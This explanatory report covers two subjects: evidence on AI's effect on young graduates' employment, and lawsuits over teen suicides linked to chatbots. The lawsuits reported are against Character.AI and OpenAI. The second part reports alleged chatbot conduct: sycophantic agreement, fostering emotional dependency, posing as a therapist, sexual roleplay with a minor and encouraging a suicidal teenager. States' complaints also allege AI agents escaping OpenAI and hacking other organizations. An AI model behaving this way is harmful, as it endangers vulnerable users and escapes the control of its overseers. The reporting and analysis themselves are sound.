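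The graduates' unemployment rate averaged 5.3 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and rose to about 5.7 percent in the fourth, according to the New York Fed. Quartz (2026) reported that it was still 5.7 percent in early 2026. A year after Amodei's forecast, unemployment among graduates was high, but no higher than when he made it. Underemployment, the share of graduates working in jobs that don't usually require a degree, reached 42.5 percent at the end of 2025, the highest since 2020.

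The comparison with other workers also has a flaw. The unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work:

unemployment rate = unemployed / (unemployed + employed)

Some of graduates' lost advantage in unemployment rates may come from other young people giving up the search for work, which lowers the rate without anyone finding a job. If ten people in a group of 100 are unemployed and three of them stop looking, the rate falls from 10 percent to 7.2 percent. Waldron notes that between 2006 and 2025 the share of young people working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points among those without a degree and by only 0.8 points among graduates.

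### What the payroll records show

Economists who want to isolate AI's effect usually compare occupations by their exposure, the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. One common measure, by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, uses ratings of the tasks in a government database of occupations:

exposure = D + ½S

D is the share of tasks that a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. S is the share for which this would also require extra software built around the model. A job with 20 tasks, six of the first kind and eight of the second, has an exposure of 0.3 + (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.5. A high score doesn't mean that the job will disappear. If AI makes accountants faster and cheaper, companies might need fewer of them, or might buy so much more accounting that they need more.

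*Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), is the best-known study using this approach. It first appeared in August 2025 and now includes data up to June 2026. The economists used records from ADP, a payroll company, and followed the same firms every month from January 2021. The sample included between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at these firms. The economists divided occupations into five groups ranked by exposure.

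Overall employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations, so there was no general collapse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, it would have been 1.10 times its old level, when it was actually 0.89 times:

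shortfall = 1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19 percent

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Earlier versions of the study emphasized declines of 13 percent and then 16 percent, but those figures were adjusted for changes at each firm, so they aren't comparable with the 19 percent.

Older workers in the same occupations had no similar shortfall. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, as measured by what users ask Claude to do. Employment was flat or rising where people use AI to complement their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge people can write down and teach, which is most of what new graduates offer, and worse at knowledge that comes from experience.

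The 19 percent figure measures a gap between young workers' employment in more exposed and less exposed jobs. Nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, so it does not mean that a fifth of young workers in exposed jobs lost them. The gap can grow without anyone being out of work, for example when someone becomes a nurse instead of a programmer. It also shrinks when the economists account for how much education each occupation requires. This could mean that something other than AI has hurt educated workers, or that AI mainly affects jobs that need education.

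The sample may also be unrepresentative. It includes few very small firms, has a larger share of jobs exposed to AI than the country as a whole, and excludes firms that closed. The gap is smaller in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed jobs had begun to diverge in some respects before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline.

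### Other studies

Government records show a similar pattern. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) measures how employment changed in highly exposed jobs relative to other jobs, and compares the results for young and older workers. Young workers' recent relative decline in exposed jobs was outside the central range for past periods without a downturn. It was also unusual in being limited to the young, because employment in exposed jobs fell for both age groups in the earlier episodes the paper examines.

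A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), measures exposure to AI by what graduates studied rather than the jobs they took. Among new graduates with the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent. Part of the earnings decline came from graduates taking jobs in lower-paying sectors. This can happen even if no employer cuts the pay for a given job, so the result does not necessarily conflict with the payroll study, which found little change in base pay.

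Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger of Harvard compared firms instead of occupations. In 2025 they examined résumés and job postings covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 American firms, and counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it had advertised for someone to integrate the technology into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell relative to other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors, while their senior employment kept rising. The weakness of this design is that firms choose whether to adopt AI, and a company already planning to employ fewer junior staff might be more interested in it.

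The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, reached the most reassuring conclusion, reporting in October 2025 that there had been no discernible disruption to the labor market in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. It calculated what share of workers would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs at the start of the period. The mix was changing only slightly faster than it had when the internet was spreading, and the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

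This does not contradict the payroll study, because young workers in exposed jobs are a small part of the workforce. If they make up 3 percent of it, an 11 percent fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.3 percent, which would be very hard to notice in economy-wide data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same combination, citing national studies from Denmark and the United States that found no discernible link between AI and overall employment, and a British study that found that firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff.

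### Interest rates, over-hiring and taxes

AI's effects are hard to measure because it arrived when companies had other reasons to hire less. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates steeply from March 2022, which made it more expensive for companies to expand. Technology companies had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back. Either could explain a weak market for junior office workers, because companies that want to save money without firing people stop hiring, which affects young people most.

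Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested both explanations. The gap remained after they accounted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and it kept widening long after rates had peaked. It also remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations. By November 2022, young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of a hiring boom does not fully explain the later fall.

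Some people instead blame a tax change, which gave companies a strong reason to employ fewer programmers but much less reason to avoid hiring young people for customer service. A 2017 law required companies, starting in 2022, to spread the deduction of their research costs, including programmers' salaries, over at least five years. Suppose a startup takes in $1 million and spends all of it on programmers in the United States. Under the old rule, it would have no taxable profit. Under the new one, it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it would owe 21 percent tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. The gap continued to grow after Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025.

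Remote work is a more serious alternative explanation. Research by the New York Fed attributes 64 percent of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since the pandemic to remote work, according to The Daily Upside. Managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet, so they may prefer to hire experienced workers. But the rise was small, from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, and most of the later period came before companies used AI heavily. Remote work could therefore explain most of that rise, and AI could explain much of what has happened since. The gap in the payroll study also remained after adjusting for remote work.

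The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* attributes young graduates' difficulties to a general shortage of hiring. It argues that employers in every industry are taking on fewer people while workers keep their jobs, and that the information sector, where AI might have the most effect, employs only 2.3 percent of young graduates. This is a good explanation for why graduates in general are struggling, but it explains the payroll results less convincingly, since low hiring everywhere would not make young people's employment rise in jobs less exposed to AI and fall in exposed ones. The information sector is also a poor stand-in for exposed work, because nearly every industry employs accountants and customer service staff.

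None of these alternatives explains the whole pattern, so AI is probably reducing junior hiring to some extent, though nobody has yet shown by how much.

### The evidence in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that the unemployment rate was 4.2 percent in June, the same as around the time of Amodei's forecast. McCrory found that workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude had not seen unemployment worsen relative to other workers, and he did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. He acknowledged weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI.

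His comparison could easily miss that group. Official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer or analyst. A graduate who settles for a café job counts as employed.

Amodei's position moved back and forth. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he said that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people could concentrate on the other 10 percent and become about ten times as productive. In June he warned again of lasting job losses. His original forecast runs until May 2030, so it could still come true, but most of the rise in unemployment he predicted would have to happen in under four years.

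In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

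The estimate depends heavily on what counts as normal growth. The report extends the trend from 2005 to 2019, which includes a severe recession. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier analysis by the economist Gad Levanon, used only 2015 to 2019, when these sectors grew by a steady 1.9 percent a year, and so found a shortfall twice as large. Neither figure measures AI's effect, and the November report said that interest rates and the end of pandemic-era hiring might also have contributed. The timing supports this, since the main white-collar sectors had been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), and hardly any company had had time by then to replace people with ChatGPT.

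The report's figures on job advertisements give more reason to suspect an effect from AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. In the economy as a whole, the share had barely changed.

### Fear for the country and for oneself

Americans are far more pessimistic about the nation's jobs than about their own. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country, and Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70 percent expected fewer job opportunities. Only about a third of workers worried about losing their own jobs. The last two columns of the table cover employed people only.

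| Poll | Expect fewer jobs nationally | Expect fewer jobs in their own industry | Very or somewhat concerned about their own job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, May 2023 | – | – | 24% |
| YouGov, July 2023 | – | – | 35% |
| YouGov, August 2024 | – | 48% | 34% |
| Quinnipiac University, April 2025 | 56% | – | 21% |
| YouGov, June 2025 | – | 31% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 70% | – | 30% |
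| YouGov, April 2026 | 64% | 41% | 36% |

YouGov finds higher levels of worry partly because it also asks about cuts to working hours and, in 2026, pay, while Quinnipiac asks whether AI may make the respondent's job obsolete. Quinnipiac recorded a 9-point rise in personal worry in a year, more than sampling error would plausibly produce, but in YouGov's polls personal worry has hardly changed since 2023.

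Most surprisingly, the share of workers who expected fewer jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025. This 17-point drop exceeds the margin of error, which is around 8 points for a change between YouGov polls because each includes only about 500 workers. During roughly the same period, YouGov found Americans becoming much more negative about AI's effects on society. Yet personal worry in its June poll, taken a month after Amodei's forecast, was no higher than in 2023. Fear for their own work therefore can't explain why Americans became more negative about AI in the first half of 2025. Job fears seem to have grown later, and the share of workers expecting fewer jobs in their industry was back up to 41 percent by April 2026.

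Few people based their expectations on direct experience. In April 2026, only 2 percent of Americans told YouGov that they had lost a job, hours or pay because AI took over some of their work, and 74 percent said this had happened to neither them nor anyone they knew. Workers whose jobs were more exposed to AI were also no more pessimistic about employment nationally. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 71 percent of white-collar workers and 73 percent of blue-collar workers expected fewer job opportunities, although chatbots threaten office work more directly.

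Several other possible effects of AI alarmed people more than job loss. When YouGov asked about 15 of them, 63 percent of respondents were very concerned about deepfakes, which ranked first, and 45 percent about the replacement of human jobs, which ranked eleventh. Several effects ranked just above jobs were within a few points, so the exact rank means little. Still, people can expect AI to destroy jobs without that being their main objection to it.

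Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac University, called the contrast between national and personal fears the "Workforce Paradox" in the university's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A year later she suggested that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out. Some of this may be wishful thinking, but people also know which parts of their own work a chatbot would get wrong and know much less about other people's work.

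The belief that AI will reduce the number of jobs nationally and a worker's belief that their own job is safe can both be correct. If AI eliminates one job in ten, there are fewer jobs, but nine in ten workers keep theirs. The questions also have different thresholds, since any decline counts as fewer jobs nationally, but a worker's job is obsolete only if all of it disappears.

The studies of hiring suggest another explanation. If employers respond to AI by not hiring, they hurt people looking for their first job, while people who already have jobs are fairly safe. YouGov and Quinnipiac asked only people with jobs about personal risk, which left out unemployed graduates and students who weren't working. A parent with a secure job would also count as unconcerned about AI's effect on their own work, even if they worried about a child who was about to graduate.

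### Adults under 30

In 2024, 61 percent of Americans under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, a lower share than among people aged 30 to 64. Pew Research Center found that this share had risen to 73 percent by June 2026, the largest increase of any age group. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 81 percent of Generation Z, defined as people born between 1997 and 2008, expected AI to reduce job opportunities.

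Pew's figures make it possible to compare this change with the change in general concern about AI.

| Age | Expect fewer jobs, 2024 | Expect fewer jobs, 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 | More concerned than excited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | 39% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | 47% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | 56% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | 59% | 59% |

Pessimism about jobs rose in every age group, though the 3-point rise among people aged 50 to 64 could be due to chance. General concern rose sharply only among the youngest adults, and it fell among people aged 50 to 64. So expecting AI to destroy jobs does not reliably make people more worried about AI overall. It may matter mainly to people who think they would have held those jobs. That fits the employment studies, which found harm to employment among people in their early twenties. Job fears are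 therefore a more plausible explanation for the continuing rise in concern among young adults than for the national rise in early 2025.

The worry extends beyond Americans and graduates. The Next Web's *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI* (2026) cites a European Commission survey that found fear of displacement was highest among younger, lower-income and less-educated workers. Most of the studies that attribute weak hiring to AI cover office jobs, so some of the most frightened workers are in occupations with little sign of its effects.

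Young Americans have other complaints about AI. Pew found that most adults under 30 expected it to reduce creativity and human connection. Most of them use chatbots, but they were as likely to say these tools hurt their own creativity as helped it.

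## Teen suicides and the safety of children using chatbots

In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Florida, sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Over the next two years, dozens of other people and at least nine American states sued chatbot companies, most often OpenAI, over harm to users, many of them teenagers. These families describe harm that has already happened, whereas fears about superintelligence and mass unemployment concern the future. The courts have yet to decide how far the companies are responsible for the harm.

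### The Character.AI case

Character.AI lets people talk to AI characters, some based on real people or on fiction. Many users treat these characters as AI companions, chatbots that provide friendship, romance or emotional support. Setzer's companions included one based on *Game of Thrones*.

Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had engaged in sexual roleplay with her son, presented itself as his romantic partner and falsely claimed to be a licensed psychotherapist. She alleged that it never told him to seek help from a human when he confided suicidal thoughts, and that in their last exchange it encouraged him to "come home" to it. A filter that checks messages one at a time could easily miss those words, because they sound romantic to anyone who doesn't know what he had said before.

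Character.AI's developers asked the court to dismiss Garcia's lawsuit, arguing that the First Amendment protects chatbot output as speech. If the output counts as speech, suing over it is like suing a novelist over a reader's death, which American courts rarely allow, whereas if the chatbot is a product, its maker can be liable for a dangerous design. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press story republished by the Free Speech Center. She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the technology.

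In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the free-speech group FIRE objected that the judge had analyzed the constitutional question only briefly and that the First Amendment had blocked similar claims against other media for decades. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a chatbot tailors its replies to what one user has just said, while a novel is the same for every reader.

No higher court resolved the question in this case. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and with families in several other states. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the terms were undisclosed and that the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed Garcia's case before any jury had decided whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death, and gave the parties 90 days to complete the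 agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

### Meta's rules and the Raine lawsuit

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported that an internal Meta document allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but called such passages mistakes and said it had removed them. Meta's employees had put this permission in writing, whereas the families suing Character.AI had to argue about what that company should have foreseen. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an investigation of Meta the next day, and on August 25, 44 attorneys general warned AI companies that they would be held accountable if they knowingly harmed children.

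The following day, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over their 16-year-old son Adam's death in April 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarizes the complaint, which says that Adam started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and came to rely on it as a confidant. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, discouraged him from letting them see that he was in danger, and gave him information about suicide methods.

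The Raines based much of their case on numbers from the chat logs. They counted 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT. OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April.

In a November filing, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Claims Journal (2025) reports that the company called his death a tragedy but said that his full chat history showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing, Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

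The two sides' numbers are compatible. ChatGPT's 1,275 mentions of suicide may include many messages urging Adam to get help, and chatbots usually write much more than their users do, so a ratio of six to one doesn't show that it encouraged him. But the other messages could still have been unsafe even though ChatGPT referred him to a helpline 100 times. The flags are more damaging to OpenAI, because they suggest that its software repeatedly detected a danger and the conversation continued anyway. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't settle whether ChatGPT harmed him, since a bad reply may do the most harm to someone already at risk.

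### How the conversations could become dangerous

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to respond to suicidal messages with sympathy and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in Britain. On the day the Raines sued, the company acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that these safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, then many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules.

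OpenAI did not explain the cause in detail, but the way language models work suggests one. A model bases each reply on both its training and the conversation so far. In a new conversation, a suicidal message closely resembles the examples used to train the model to recommend help. After hundreds of messages in which the model has played an intimate friend, that role may influence the reply more than those examples do.

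Testing could have missed this. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI had tested its models' safety almost entirely with isolated prompts, although it had designed GPT-4o, the model Adam used, for long conversations. That October, OpenAI reported that its latest models gave acceptable answers more than 95 percent of the time on a new test set of difficult long conversations.

ChatGPT's memory feature also allegedly contributed to the harm. It stores facts about a user and brings them into later conversations, which makes the chatbot seem more like someone who knows the user. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had recorded that Adam was 16 and considered the chatbot his "primary lifeline", and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents argue that OpenAI therefore had the information it needed to recognize a child in trouble. Yet the complaint says the company's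 moderation software rated the self-harm risk of the last image he uploaded as zero, which could happen if the software judged the image without the months of conversation before it.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, could make these problems worse. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer agreement. For most users, this is annoying or mildly misleading. But if someone says that life is hopeless, the chatbot may treat this as an insight, and the person may then say something darker and get agreement again.

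The best-known example came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and users began sharing responses in which it praised terrible ideas. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. It explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. Adam had died two weeks before the update, so it can't have contributed to his death. The rollback restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, the model his parents blame for his death. In August, a few weeks before his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had in rare cases failed to recognize signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

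### What OpenAI's user numbers mean

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

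0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once.

The 1.2 million figure is uncertain because explicit signs of suicidal intent are rare and hard to detect. OpenAI warned that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real cases. Suppose one user in 1,000 is at risk, and the system catches 80 percent of them but also flags 0.07 percent of everyone else. It would then flag 640,000 people who are at risk and about 560,000 who are not, for a total of 1.2 million. The real number could be much lower if OpenAI didn't correct for such errors, or higher if the system misses many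 people.

Even a perfect count would not show that chatbots cause suicide. In government surveys, about one in 20 American adults reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many such people among its users, and some will turn to a chatbot because they are already suicidal.

OpenAI's Sam Altman produced a more alarming number in an interview with Tucker Carlson in September 2025. He reasoned that about 15,000 people worldwide die by suicide each week and about 10 percent of the world's population uses ChatGPT:

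15,000 × 0.10 = 1,500 deaths a week

Altman said that these people had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and that "we probably didn't save their lives". Raine (2025), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that Altman's estimate showed he knew what the stakes were. But the calculation uses no information about what anyone discussed with ChatGPT. It assumes that users have the same suicide rate as everyone else, which is what would happen if ChatGPT had no effect. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 10 percent, there would be 150 more or fewer deaths a week, but Altman's estimate would be the same.

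### Research on harm and benefit

To find out whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them over a long period. Suicide is rare enough that the study would have to be enormous. So far, researchers have mostly measured things that are easier to observe, such as what chatbots say and how lonely their users feel.

A study led by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation, published on the day the Raines sued, tested how ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about suicide. The chatbots generally refused to answer the most dangerous questions but were inconsistent on those of intermediate risk. McBain said "We need some guardrails" because it is unclear whether a chatbot is offering treatment, advice or companionship, and an innocuous conversation can go in various directions (Fortune, 2025). The researchers asked each question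 separately, so the study probably underestimates problems that appear only in long conversations.

In early 2025 researchers at MIT and OpenAI reported on an experiment in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for four weeks. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot. Loneliness may therefore have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

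There is also some evidence of benefit. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, an AI companion, and 3 percent, or about 30 people, said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. They may be right, but the survey had no comparison group and could not include anyone who had died by suicide because of Replika. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon described getting many messages from very depressed people who said that a chatbot, almost always GPT-4o, was keeping them from an even darker place. He thought this was probably good unless the chatbot was also keeping them from something better, which he considered almost impossible to judge from outside.

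None of these three studies tested teenagers. Prinstein (2025), in *Written Testimony of Mitchell J. Prinstein*, told senators on behalf of the American Psychological Association that technology was developing far faster than research. He argued that Congress should act anyway, because decades of work on child development show how much young people need human relationships. This is a sensible reason for caution, but he inferred it from what psychologists know about children rather than from studies of how chatbots affect them. Prinstein also saw immense potential for AI in healthcare and said that AI toys could give young children opportunities to learn if companies designed them with children's well-being in mind.

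OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the new GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 91 percent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The company designed and scored the test, and the clinicians who rated the models' responses agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI later gave its models summaries of safety-relevant context from earlier conversations, and reported that this improved GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 39 percent. The change addresses the Raines' complaint about lost context, but its effect on deaths is unknown.

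### Congress, regulators and new limits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots on September 11, 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI's developer and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and limit the chatbots' effects on children. The orders were for a study, so they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

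Five days later, three parents testified at what Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes as lawmakers' first major hearing on the safety of AI chatbots. Hawley chaired it, and Richard Durbin was the senior Democrat. Garcia asked Congress to protect the state laws that let families sue, forbid "romantic or sensual" output to children, and require age checks, safety testing and crisis protocols. Raine demanded that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. OpenAI had just announced a 120-day plan that included sending conversations with signs of acute distress to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Raine replied that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into one week but now needed months to protect children.

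Governor Newsom signed California's SB 243 on October 13. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. At least every three hours, the companies must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by violations can sue. On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the bill could amount to a total ban for minors.

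Character.AI went further than SB 243 required. Later that month it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters and introduce age checks. Lawyers for the families doubted how well this would work, and Nolan reports that they also worried about how suddenly losing access would affect emotionally dependent teenagers.

### Teenagers' use and the public's reaction

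A 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology, found that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. *Critical Questions for Congress in Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Keesing and Sunderland, 2025) reports that about one in three relied on them for social interaction or relationships. More than half used them at least a few times a month.

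The 72 percent figure probably includes a lot of casual use, because Common Sense Media counted teenagers who had tried a companion even once. Some of them may also have counted ordinary chatbots as companions. Pew Research Center surveyed American teenagers that autumn and found that 64 percent used chatbots of any kind, including for homework, and about three in ten used them every day. Companions are only one kind of chatbot, so fewer teenagers should use them than use chatbots overall. Either survey shows that at least a large minority of parents had a child using this technology.

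Many of those parents may not have known about the danger. Raine told senators that he and his wife had thought ChatGPT was a study tool, and that after their son's death they first looked for bullying or trouble on social media. Publicity about the case could have alarmed parents who had made the same assumption, even if chatbots' behavior had not changed.

National polls show little sign of this. Negative expectations about AI in YouGov's polling were at their lowest six weeks after Garcia sued. They did not clearly rise between the August 2025 and January 2026 polls, although the Reuters report on Meta, the Raine lawsuit, the Senate hearing and the new California law all came in that period.

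However, a survey question about society in general may not capture a parent's new worry about how their teenager uses a phone. The political reaction was much easier to see. Republicans and Democrats who disagreed about regulating AI companies worked together on hearings and investigations, and child safety became an argument for letting states pass their own AI laws. Politicians' behavior is indirect evidence of public opinion, but they evidently expected voters to approve.

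### The lawsuits in 2026

Seven more parties sued OpenAI in November 2025, according to PolitiFact, and by October 2026 the company faced dozens of private suits. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). British Columbia sued in September.

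On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Their main charge is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged violence, suicide and delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, and that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to keep people talking. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Lawsuits against social media companies had made similar allegations, and in August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram.

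Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, also responded to Altman, who had told Politico that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. "We refuse to accept that," Bird said, according to *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026).

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children, including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that no system could be perfect. It had released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that the states' allegations may all concern events before that release. But the week before the suits, Common Sense Media had reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended and urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it could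 offer teenagers a safe product.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who represents families suing OpenAI, called the states' suits the most significant coordinated state action against an AI company. They were much smaller than the 2023 litigation against Meta, which involved 42 attorneys general. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. That makes the suits look partisan, but it also means that officials from the president's party were suing a company his administration had promoted.

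Five private suits were filed the same week. In one, the parents of 15-year-old Mathias Habib allege that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT convinced him that life was suffering. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, says he had no history of mental health problems. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI could not use its defense from the Raine case, that the risk predated use of the chatbot. A California court is handling many of the private cases together. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who still did not know, in late 2026, whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

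### Child safety and superintelligence

The state lawsuits against OpenAI combine concerns about children's safety with concerns about advanced AI. The states accuse the company of creating rogue agents, including those that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and Idaho blames it for "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving AI unless OpenAI can show that the AI is aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). People worried about superintelligence had wanted such limits for years before states sought them in these consumer protection suits, which are mainly about children.

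The eight states share the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found large identical passages in their complaints. The complaints may combine these worries because of one legal team's strategy, so the states' agreement may not be strong evidence that the worries have merged. Only Iowa made the testing of autonomous agents a separate legal claim.

The two groups do share a grievance. The Raines allege in their complaint that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o, and that leading safety researchers left after the rushed launch. People who fear losing control of AI had criticized OpenAI for the same things. A company that cuts safety testing to beat a competitor could release a chatbot that harms a teenager, or eventually a much more powerful system that nobody can control.

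In November 2026, the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, joined the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI in suing five AI companies, mainly over loss of control rather than children's safety. A report labeled as the Heat Initiative's and hosted by another parents' group had been among the sources for Garcia's Senate testimony 14 months earlier. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with AI agents escaping from OpenAI and hacking other organizations, then lists an intrusion into an Australian health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police.

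The bereaved parents have mostly made narrower requests. None of Garcia's requests to the Senate concerned superintelligence, and Raine demanded only that OpenAI make ChatGPT safe or withdraw one model. Age checks and crisis protocols would not slow the development of more powerful AI, and a ban on self-improving AI would not protect teenagers from existing chatbots. The litigation began with Character.AI, which was never a leading contender to build superintelligence.

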